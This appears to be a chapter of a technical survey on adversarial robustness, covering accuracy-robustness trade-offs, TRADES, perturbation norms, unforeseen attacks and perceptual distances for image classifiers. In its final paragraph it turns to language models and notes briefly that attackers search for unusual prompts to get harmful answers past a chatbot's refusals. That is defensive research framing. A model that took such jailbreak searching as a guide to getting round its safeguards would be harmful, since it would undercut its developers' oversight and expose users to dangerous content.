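The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry's group reached 95.2% accuracy on clean test images with ordinary training and 87.3% with PGD training. That loss matters because most systems receive far more ordinary inputs than adversarial ones. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car, which will mostly encounter regular street signs. The car's designer may decide to forgo robustness if it makes the car worse at reading those signs.

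Researchers disagree about whether the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. If the data make high clean accuracy incompatible with high robust accuracy, even the best possible weights have a high adversarial risk, so the fourth condition for robustness cannot hold. If the training methods cause the loss, better methods could remove it.

### A problem that forces a choice

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial problem in which no classifier can have both. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

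$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.95, $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03. The strong feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. A single weak feature is nearly useless, since its sign matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01. It has the wrong sign only when it falls more than three standard deviations below its mean, so it is right about 99.9% of the time.

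An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03 by moving each one against the label. Their average then gives the wrong label about 99.9% of the time. The same change hardly affects the strong feature, which is still at least 0.94 if it started at 1.

A classifier could combine both kinds of feature, so Tsipras and colleagues proved a bound for every possible classifier. If its clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$ and the attacker's limit is at least $2\eta$, then

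$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The 99% row shows how the bound works. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs. A classifier that errs on 1% of all inputs must classify at least four fifths of that 5% correctly, which means following the weak features over the strong one. When the strong feature is right, the attacker reverses the weak features, making the input statistically identical to an unaltered input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier therefore follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time and gets those inputs wrong. It classifies at most a fifth of the 95% correctly, which is 19% of all inputs. On the other 5%, the attack makes both kinds of feature wrong,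 so those inputs add nothing to this maximum.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attacker. Tsipras's team proved that adversarial training finds this classifier for a support vector machine with a slightly higher $\eta$ of 0.04. Ordinary training instead gives more than 99% accuracy on clean data and less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training therefore lowers clean accuracy by at least four points and raises accuracy under attack by about 94 points.

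The bound holds even for a classifier that knows the distribution exactly, so more data would not remove it. It requires the strong feature to be wrong sometimes, because if $p$ were 1, that feature alone would give perfect clean and robust accuracy. It also requires that nothing else in the input identifies the label. The theorem proves that clean and robust accuracy can conflict, but it does not show that they do for photographs.

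The team found some evidence of similar behaviour on real images when it trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave them none. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier, and adding the weaker ones back raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness. However, the task is easy and the models are very simple.

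### Predictive features that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Ilyas and colleagues, looks for fragile but predictive features in photographs. A feature here is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two labels, it is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive, so that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

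so that it still tends to agree after the attacker has done its worst. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test, like the weak features in the artificial problem.

Nobody can list the features of a deep network one by one, so the team tested for them indirectly:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and pick a target class at random, say cat.
2. Alter the image slightly, until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
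3. Label the altered image "cat" and put it in a new training set.
4. Train a new network on this set alone, then test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

To a person, the photographs in the new training set seem randomly labelled, yet the network trained on them scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10. If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the original network, the new network would have learned nothing useful and scored about 10%.

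In a harder version, the target depended on the original class, so that every dog might become a "cat". What people can see in the images then points consistently to the wrong label, and a network that relied on it would do worse than chance. The new network still did much better than chance. (Restricted ImageNet sorts some of the ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish.)

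| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target fixed by class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the reverse experiment, the team rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. This suggests that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because it stops the network from using other features that help on clean images. Those other features also help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Among five architectures, those that learned more from the relabelled images were also easier to fool with adversarial examples made on the original network.

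Several research groups published replies to Ilyas's team in the journal *Distill* in 2019. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit non-robust features. These examples do not transfer between networks, and a network cannot learn to classify ordinary images from them. Some adversarial examples are therefore just quirks of one model. Ilyas's team accept that their account does not cover every case.

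Gabriel Goh checked whether the alterations had added robust features to the random-target images, and found that these could account for only a small amount of the test accuracy. He also noted a gap in the definitions, which would count a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one as a useful non-robust feature. Ilyas and his co-authors answered that a network trained on such mixtures could not have done well in the relabelling experiment. The philosophy paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that even the groups that began as sceptics replicated and extended the findings.

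*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a different objection, that the definition of usefulness is too narrow. It proposes counting a feature as useful only if it helps across several learning paradigms, not just supervised classification. This is a reasonable test of whether a feature reflects something important about the world, but it matters less for clean accuracy on a classification benchmark, because a feature that helps only with classification still raises the score.

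Even if photographs contain many non-robust features, robustness need not reduce accuracy. Ilyas's team describe a problem in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Ordinary training picks up fragile features instead, but adversarial training finds that classifier. Proving that a loss of accuracy is unavoidable therefore also requires showing that robust features alone are not enough for full accuracy. Tsipras and his colleagues ensured this in their problem by making the robust feature wrong 5% of the time.

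### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, let the developer choose the balance between clean and robust accuracy. They start from an exact split of the error under the worst attack:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that an allowed alteration can push across its decision boundary. Mądry's wide CIFAR-10 network had a natural error of 12.7% and an error of 54.2% under 20-step PGD, so its boundary error was at least 41.5%.

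A simple example shows how natural and robust accuracy can conflict. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their labels alternate between positive and negative in strips of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the strips has no natural error, but every input lies within $\epsilon$ of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels every input positive is wrong on half of them, but it has no boundary, so its robust error is also 50%.

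PGD training minimises the loss on altered images, which mixes the two kinds of error. The method of Zhang and colleagues, TRADES, gives each its own term:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon)} D\big(p_\theta(x),\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of probabilities the model gives to the labels, and $D$ measures how much two such lists differ. Raghunathan and colleagues, in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), describe $D$ as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The original paper writes the weight $\beta$ as $1/\lambda$.

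The $L$ term rewards correct answers on clean images. The $D$ term rewards giving the same answer throughout the perturbation set, whether or not that answer is correct. The inner search is PGD, except that it has to start from a tiny random alteration, because at the clean image the two lists are identical and the gradient of $D$ is zero.

The weight $\beta$ determines which kind of model has the lower loss. This example compares two models on one image with two possible labels, using made-up probabilities and a loss that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

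| Model | Correct label, clean image | Correct label, worst altered image | Loss with $\beta=1$ | Loss with $\beta=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 90% | 60% | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| Cautious | 70% | 60% | 0.38 | 0.49 |

The confident model has the lower loss at $\beta = 1$, but raising $\beta$ to 6 gives the cautious model the lower loss because its answer changes less under attack.

Zhang's team measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a limit of 0.031, which is about 8/255:

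| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about four. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only six more points and lowered clean accuracy by another five. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.1, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points.

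These results show a trade-off within one method, but another method might do better on both measures. With a wide network and $\beta = 1$, TRADES reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the network that Mądry's group had released. At least part of that network's loss in clean accuracy was therefore avoidable.

### Whether the classes are too close together

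Yang's group reject the premise that the classes overlap or touch. The classes overlap in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak features, being normally distributed, can take any values in either class. In Zhang's example the strips touch. If any two images from different classes are instead at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member is perfectly accurate, and no alteration smaller than $r$ can fool it. The altered image is less than $r$ from its original, so it must be more than $r$ from every possible member of every other class.

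Yang and colleagues measured these distances in the L-infinity norm. They excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Perturbation limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
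| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

Every distance is more than twice the limit, even with the larger limits common elsewhere, 0.3 for MNIST and 4/255 for ImageNet. Yang's team conclude that the trade-off on such images is not intrinsic.

Their conclusion is stronger than their measurements support. Constructing the ideal classifier requires every image that a class could contain, but only the training images are available. A new photograph of a cat may be closer to a training image of a dog than to any training image of a cat. The team acknowledges that distances within a sample do not establish separation across the whole distribution.

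The separation test is also easy to pass. The L-infinity distance is the largest difference in any single value, and two unrelated photographs will nearly always differ by at least 0.212, or 54/255, in one or more of their 3,072 values. Most pairs of images would therefore pass even with shuffled labels, when there would be nothing to learn. Separation removes one argument that the loss of accuracy is inevitable, but it doesn't show that a learner can avoid that loss. The classes may also be closer together among altered images, some of which people no longer label as the original class.

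The experiments are better evidence for Yang's position. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of clean test images. An ordinary network classified 100% of the training images and 93.81% of the test images correctly. Adversarial training therefore reduced accuracy mainly on images the network had not seen.

If poor generalisation is the cause, techniques that improve it should help with both kinds of accuracy. Dropout did so for TRADES with $\beta = 3$:

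| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | TRADES | 91.85% | 54.37% |
| SVHN | TRADES with dropout | 94.10% | 62.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 85.55% | 46.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES with dropout | 86.43% | 49.01% |

Ordinary training with dropout still had higher clean accuracy, by about 2.6 points on SVHN and 7.4 on CIFAR-10. Dropout helped plain PGD training less consistently, raising clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.7 points but slightly lowering robust accuracy.

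### Whether more data would remove the cost

Raghunathan and colleagues attribute part of the loss in clean accuracy to limited data. Even when a classifier that is accurate on both clean and adversarial inputs exists, training on a small sample may not find it. They argue that the loss need not come from the distribution itself, so training on more images could reduce it.

Their remedy, robust self-training, again relies on extra images labelled by an ordinary network. The robust network learns to match those labels and to keep its answers stable under attack, so it can gain the ordinary network's accuracy on clean images.

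Yang's group tried a version of robust self-training that used only the labelled images, and it mostly traded robust accuracy for clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, PGD training reached 83.51% clean accuracy and 43.51% robust accuracy, while this version reached between 83.87% and 85.11% clean accuracy and between 39.58% and 41.75% robust accuracy.

An experiment by Tsipras's team fits the limited-data explanation less well. They trained networks on subsets of the training data of different sizes. With few images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, but the benefit shrank as they added images and became a loss on the full datasets. If a shortage of data were the only cause, the loss should have been largest on the small subsets. The trend might still reverse with far more data than these datasets contain.

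Wang suggests another cause, the network's final layer. The usual final layer multiplies the features by weights, which makes it more sensitive to small changes in the features than a distance-based layer is. This helps the network tell similar classes apart but also makes it easier to attack. A less sensitive layer tends to be more robust, but it has done worse on datasets with many classes. Because the final layer is a design choice, this explanation doesn't imply that the data make the trade-off unavoidable.

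The theorems are compatible because they assume different distributions. Nobody has shown that CIFAR-10 or ImageNet resembles the problem Tsipras and colleagues studied closely enough for their bound to apply. The gains from TRADES and dropout show that part of the observed loss of ordinary accuracy came from the training methods, but nobody has yet shown that all of it did.

### How much accuracy robust models give up now

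Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without giving the accuracy of an ordinary version of the same network. *VanillaBench*, the July 2026 benchmark, supplies this comparison for the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, which date from 2018 to 2024. It uses the published accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture or, where there is no such figure, a related architecture as a proxy.

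| Dataset and limit | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean gap, with proxies (points) | Mean gap, exact matches only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 8.52 | 8.52 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 17.47 | 13.96 |

Of the 184 models with a comparison, 94 are compared with a proxy rather than an exact match. The proxies make little difference on CIFAR-10, and none were used for ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 average of 17.47 points is probably too high. *VanillaBench* lists the most robust CIFAR-100 model, which scores 75.13%, as 20.21 points below its proxy. This implies that the proxy scores 95.34%, which is the benchmark's figure for the same proxy on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. The average over exact matches, 13.96 points,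 is more reliable, although it covers only ten models.

The most robust model on each of the four lists uses MeanSparse. *VanillaBench* compares these models with the best ordinary classifier of any architecture:

| Dataset and norm | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best ordinary model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 93.60% | 75.28% | 99.50% | 5.9 |
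| ImageNet, L-infinity | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | 12.2 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 21.0 |

These gaps reflect differences in architecture as well as the accuracy lost to robustness. The L2 model scores 0.17 points above its proxy. The L-infinity model for CIFAR-10 is only 2.4 points below an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, a smaller network of the same family, which scores 96.0%. However, about a quarter of the robust models on that list were trained on additional data. An ordinary network trained on the same data might well beat its published score, in which case the matched comparison understates the loss of accuracy.

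Adversarial training lowers the clean accuracy of small networks trained without extra data by about as much as it did in 2017. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a PGD-trained ResNet-18 reaches 85.04% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 44.28% under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* lists 93.02% clean accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-18, about eight points higher. Gonçalves and colleagues compare eight additions to PGD training, including their own, which gives the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, 47.28%, but lowers clean accuracy to 84.37%. Another, RiFT, raises clean accuracy to 85.57% and accuracy under AutoAttack to 46.21%, closing about half a point of the gap in clean accuracy.

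## Choosing the perturbation set

The first two conditions for robustness concern the choice of perturbation set. The set has to be large enough to contain what attackers will do, but small enough that the right answer stays the same throughout. If the norm matched human perception, a developer could satisfy both conditions by setting the limit just below the point where the class changes. The usual norms don't match it, so the same limit can exclude a harmless two-pixel shift of the image and allow a change that turns one object into another.

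### One norm in training, another in the attack

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* compares CIFAR-10 networks of the same architecture, each trained with PGD under a different norm. In the last column, an image counts as robust only if it withstands every attack under all three norms. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values.

| Norm in training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity, 0.03 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | All three |
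|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| L1 | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |

The L-infinity network loses about two thirds of its robust accuracy when the attacker switches to L1. The two limits allow very different changes. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.03 gives an L1 norm of 92, far above the limit of 12. But an L1 attacker can turn four pixels from black to white, which the L-infinity limit doesn't allow.

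Some robustness does transfer between norms. The L-infinity network was almost as robust under L2 as the network trained for L2. The L1 network did badly even under its own norm. It held up reasonably well against L1 PGD, but attacks that don't use gradients defeated it.

Attackers can also rotate or shift an image instead of making a perturbation bounded by a norm. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network against L-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255. The network was 71.0% accurate under that attack, but 8.7% accurate when the attacker could instead rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels.

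### Conflicts between kinds of robustness

Tramèr and Boneh proved that training against more attacks cannot always fix this. They used the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many weak ones. As before, there are 10,000 weak features with a mean of 0.03, which an L-infinity attacker with a limit of 0.06 can reverse.

An L1 attacker with a limit of 2 can instead flip the strong feature from $+1$ to $-1$. The same attacker could change the sum of the weak features, which is about 300, by only 2. The choice of norm therefore determines which feature is robust.

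No classifier can withstand both attackers. If the L1 attacker flips the strong feature of a positive example, and the L-infinity attacker reverses the weak features of a negative one, both examples end up with a negative strong feature and weak features that lean positive. The classifier can't tell them apart, so whichever label it chooses is wrong for one of them. Averaged over the two attackers, the error of any classifier is at least 50%, which is no better than always answering $+1$.

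Tramèr and Boneh found nearly the same conflict between L-infinity changes and small rotations or shifts, because a shift can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. They point out that their distributions are much simpler than real data, so the theorem doesn't show that the same conflict arises with photographs.

### Training on several norms at once

To train for several norms, the developer replaces the perturbation set with the union of the individual sets:

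$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\delta\,\in\,\mathcal{B}_\infty\cup\,\mathcal{B}_2\cup\,\mathcal{B}_1} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i)$$

The attacker may pick a different norm for each image. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of approximating the inner maximum, both of which run a separate attack for each norm. The "max" strategy trains only on the altered image with the highest loss, while the "avg" strategy trains on all of them. Computation grows in proportion to the number of norms.

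Multi steepest descent, the method proposed in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combines the norms within a single search:

1. From the current alteration, take one step for each norm. The L-infinity step moves every value by the same amount, the L2 step follows the gradient, and the L1 step changes only the values with the largest gradients.
2. Project each result back into its own set.
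3. Keep the result with the highest loss and start the next step from there.

A search can therefore start with an L1 step and continue with an L-infinity one.

| Training | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | CIFAR-10, all three norms | MNIST, L-infinity | MNIST, all three norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 50.7% | 15.6% | 90.3% | 3.7% |
| Max | 44.9% | 34.9% | 51.0% | 42.1% |
| Avg | 42.5% | 40.6% | 65.2% | 34.9% |
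| Multi steepest descent | 48.0% | 47.0% | 62.7% | 58.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the new method lowers accuracy under L-infinity attacks by less than three points and triples accuracy against all three norms. The MNIST network's accuracy under L-infinity attacks falls by almost 28 points.

Gradient masking explains part of the difficulty of training against several norms at once on MNIST. L-infinity training produces networks that threshold pixel brightness. An L1 or L2 attacker can push a black pixel past the threshold, but PGD has no gradient to follow until the pixel gets there. Tramèr and Boneh found that networks trained on all three norms learned the same thresholds and seemed robust under L1 and L2, but gradient-free attacks reduced their accuracy to 52%. PGD training can therefore lower its loss by masking gradients, contrary to what researchers had believed.

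Training on each kind of change separately still leaves out mixtures of them. Tramèr and Boneh considered an attacker who uses a share $\beta$ of one budget and $1-\beta$ of another. For a linear classifier, mixing norms gives the attacker no advantage, because the damage is a weighted average of what the two attacks would do alone. Their CIFAR-10 network behaved in roughly the same way, and its accuracy fell only from 61.1% to 58.0% when the attacker mixed L-infinity and L1 changes. Combining L-infinity changes with rotations and shifts did more harm, reducing accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST, although training had covered both kinds of change.

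### Attacks that the developer did not foresee

Real attackers may use a change that nobody thought to include. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a test for this on 100 ImageNet classes. It has six attacks that developers should not use in training:

- L1 changes
- elastic warping of the image
- changes to the frequencies that JPEG compression stores
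- simulated fog
- simulated snow
- Gabor noise, a striped texture

The attacker optimises each of them against the network, for example by adjusting the brightness and direction of the snowflakes.

Each attack is run at six sizes. The score is the network's total accuracy across those sizes, as a percentage of the total achieved by the best networks trained on that attack. A score of 100 means the network does as well as if its developer had known the attack in advance.

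| L-infinity limit in training (0 to 255 scale) | Clean accuracy | Score under L-infinity | Mean score on the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

L-infinity training with a perturbation limit of up to 4 also helps against types of attack not used in training. As the limit rises from 8 to 16, the score against L-infinity attacks keeps rising, but the score against those other attacks falls. A developer who tested only against L-infinity attacks would therefore choose a network that is worse against the others.

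Training under L2 did better, with a mean score of 50.7, and improved results on every unforeseen attack except fog. Adding L-infinity doubled the computation and raised the score only to 50.9. Kang and colleagues also tested AugMix, which mixes random distortions into the training images, on a standard network without adversarial training. It raised the network's score from 13.2 to 23.2, still well below that of L2 training, but it also raised clean accuracy from 94.2% to 95.1%.

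A later benchmark, MultiRobustBench (2023), covers more attacks. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing, that the benchmark tested 16 models against nine attacks, each at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the worst combination of attack and strength, the models did worse than random guessing. Talluri also describes a 2025 method that continues training as new attacks appear, but it offers no guarantee against kinds of attack it has not yet covered.

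### When an allowed change alters the right answer

A larger perturbation set can include attacks that the designer did not foresee, but robust classification becomes impossible if the set grows too large. If every pixel can change by half its range, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so no classifier can exceed 10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes.

Conflicts can begin at much smaller limits. Yang and colleagues found that at MNIST's usual limit of 0.3, no two training digits of different classes are close enough for their perturbation sets to overlap. But this finding doesn't cover the images between those digits, which aren't in the dataset but which people can still read.

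*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied invariance-based adversarial examples. These are inputs altered so that their true class changes but the model's prediction does not, the reverse of the usual adversarial example. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5, and robust networks still classified it as a 3.

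To find such images automatically, the team took 100 random test digits. For each one, they searched the dataset for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to look more like it, within the limit. One team member also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the results. The table gives the share of digits for which at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label.

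| L-infinity limit | Automatic changes | Changes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

People can usually read a digit after random changes of 0.3, but not always after changes chosen to turn it into another digit. If 21% of digits can change class within the limit, a classifier that agrees with people can keep the original label under attack on at most 79% of them. But the certified MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested is proven to be at least 93.32% accurate at 0.3. The 79% is rough because it comes from a sample of 100 digits, but the difference is too large to be chance, so some of the answers counted as correct in the network's certified accuracy must be ones that people would call wrong.

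The team showed this directly with another certified network, with a proven accuracy of at least 87% at a limit of 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 examples made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it concerns the original labels, which no longer fit many of these examples.

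Adversarial training makes these errors more common. When the altered digits had changed people's answers at a limit of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time and a PGD-trained network never did. Agreement fell as the training limit rose, and even networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. This excessive invariance continues beyond the limit used in training, where robustness to PGD mostly ends.

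A network can learn to ignore changes that matter and still do well on test digits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that are too robust. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, though it isn't what makes a digit an 8. Changes of 0.4 hardly affect it, and ordinary test images don't expose the shortcut. Rotating and shifting the training digits reduced the problem, but networks trained with large limits still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

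Most of this evidence comes from MNIST, the only one of these datasets on which networks withstand large changes. Photographs have the same problem in principle. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple. This took an L2 change of 19, but a random change of the same size was invisible. An L2 limit of 19 or more requires the network to label the pineapple image a goldfinch, while a smaller limit excludes some invisible changes. On CIFAR-10, the human study of attacked images found that the class had changed at 8/255, though only in a few percent of cases.

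A better measure of distance would help, but constructing a perfect one would be as hard as solving the classification task. Under a perfect measure, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. A developer could then take one labelled example per class and classify every new image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

### Distance as people perceive it

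An imperfect measure could still be better than a norm on pixels. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to define the set as all changes that people wouldn't notice. They approximate human judgement with LPIPS, a distance that compares how a neural network responds to two images. They pass both images through the network, scale the internal activations so that no layer dominates because of its size, and join them into one long vector $\phi(x)$. The perturbation set is then

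$$\{\tilde{x} : \|\phi(\tilde{x}) - \phi(x)\|_2 \le \epsilon\}$$

A slight shift or change of colour can alter many pixels greatly while barely affecting these activations, so the set contains changes that an L-infinity limit excludes.

Searching this set is harder than searching a norm ball, because there is no simple way to project an image back into it. Their strongest attack therefore replaces the limit with a penalty:

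$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\ \Big[\max_{j\ne y}\big(z_j(\tilde{x}) - z_y(\tilde{x})\big) - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\ \|\phi(\tilde{x})-\phi(x)\|_2 - \epsilon\big)\Big]$$

Here $z_j$ is the classifier's score for label $j$. The first term measures how far the highest-scoring wrong label is ahead of the correct one, and the second is zero unless the image leaves the perturbation set. The attack adjusts $\lambda$ during the search to keep the final image inside the set. Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of the same search.

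The team tested it on 100 ImageNet classes with L-infinity, L2, JPEG, warping and recolouring attacks. An image counted as robust only if all five attacks failed.

| Training | Accuracy under all five attacks |
|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 0.5% |
| PGD, L2 | 12.3% |
| Perceptual | 32.5% |

Perceptual training used none of the five attacks, so the result is good evidence that the choice of distance matters. However, the trained network still failed on two thirds of the images, and a perceptual attack from the same paper reduced the accuracy of the most robust network in the study to 2.4%.

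In a study with online workers, LPIPS matched people's judgements well across seven kinds of alteration, which supports using it for those alterations. But LPIPS is computed by a neural network, and an attacker might find images that it rates as close but people do not. A perturbation set based on LPIPS also leaves out visible changes that don't affect the class, such as a sticker on part of a photograph.

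### Whether small changes match real attackers

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object to the assumption that an attacker needs to go unnoticed at all. They argue that most papers on defences study "toy games" that don't correspond to any specific security concern. In their account, real attackers face one of several restrictions:

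| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can detect | The usual assumption behind small limits |
| A given input with any changes that keep its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Any input that seems genuine to a person | An advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant |
| Any input with the required content or function | A malicious program that still works |
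| Anything | A command to a voice assistant when nobody is listening |

A limit on the size of the perturbation may matter little to some attackers. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match, for example, can try to get it past a copyright filter by cropping the picture or filming a television screen. Viewers will notice the change, but they won't object because they only want to watch the match.

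The standard test also fixes the attacker's starting point by supplying a random image to alter. An attacker who can choose any image can look for one that the model already gets wrong, and even the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench misclassifies 6.4% of clean images. Gilmer and colleagues exempt some older work from their criticism, including research on spam filters that justified the limits it set on attackers by how real spammers behave.

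Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) defend the simple sets in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They call resistance to small changes a "necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness" and consider it precise enough to compare defences. Achieving it is still a largely unsolved problem after a decade of work, and they argue that there is little hope for vaguer problems if researchers can't solve one this well defined.

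Robustness to small perturbations is necessary for security, because an attacker who can make obvious changes can also make faint ones. This argument fails when the allowed changes can alter the correct label, as they can on MNIST at an L-infinity limit of 0.3, because a classifier that labelled images as people do would then fail the test. The argument also doesn't justify ranking defences by their L-infinity scores, since tests by Kang and colleagues show that those scores can rise while robustness to other attacks falls.

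The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Gilmer and colleagues criticise papers that claim to improve security, but accept that there are other reasons to study small changes. Rando and colleagues likewise want each paper to state whether it addresses a real vulnerability or a scientific question. They worry more about research on language models, which almost always lets the attacker submit any text and so gives up the fixed limit that made defences comparable.

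## Adversarial training of language models

A developer who wants a chatbot to refuse requests for help with serious crimes has much the same problem as the designer of a robust classifier. The model refuses ordinary versions of such requests, but someone who searches for an unusual prompt may still get a harmful answer. In adversarial training, the developer searches for such prompts before attackers find them and trains the model to refuse them. With text, it is harder to run the search, to limit what the attacker may change and to define a wrong answer.

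### Discrete inputs and unclear labels

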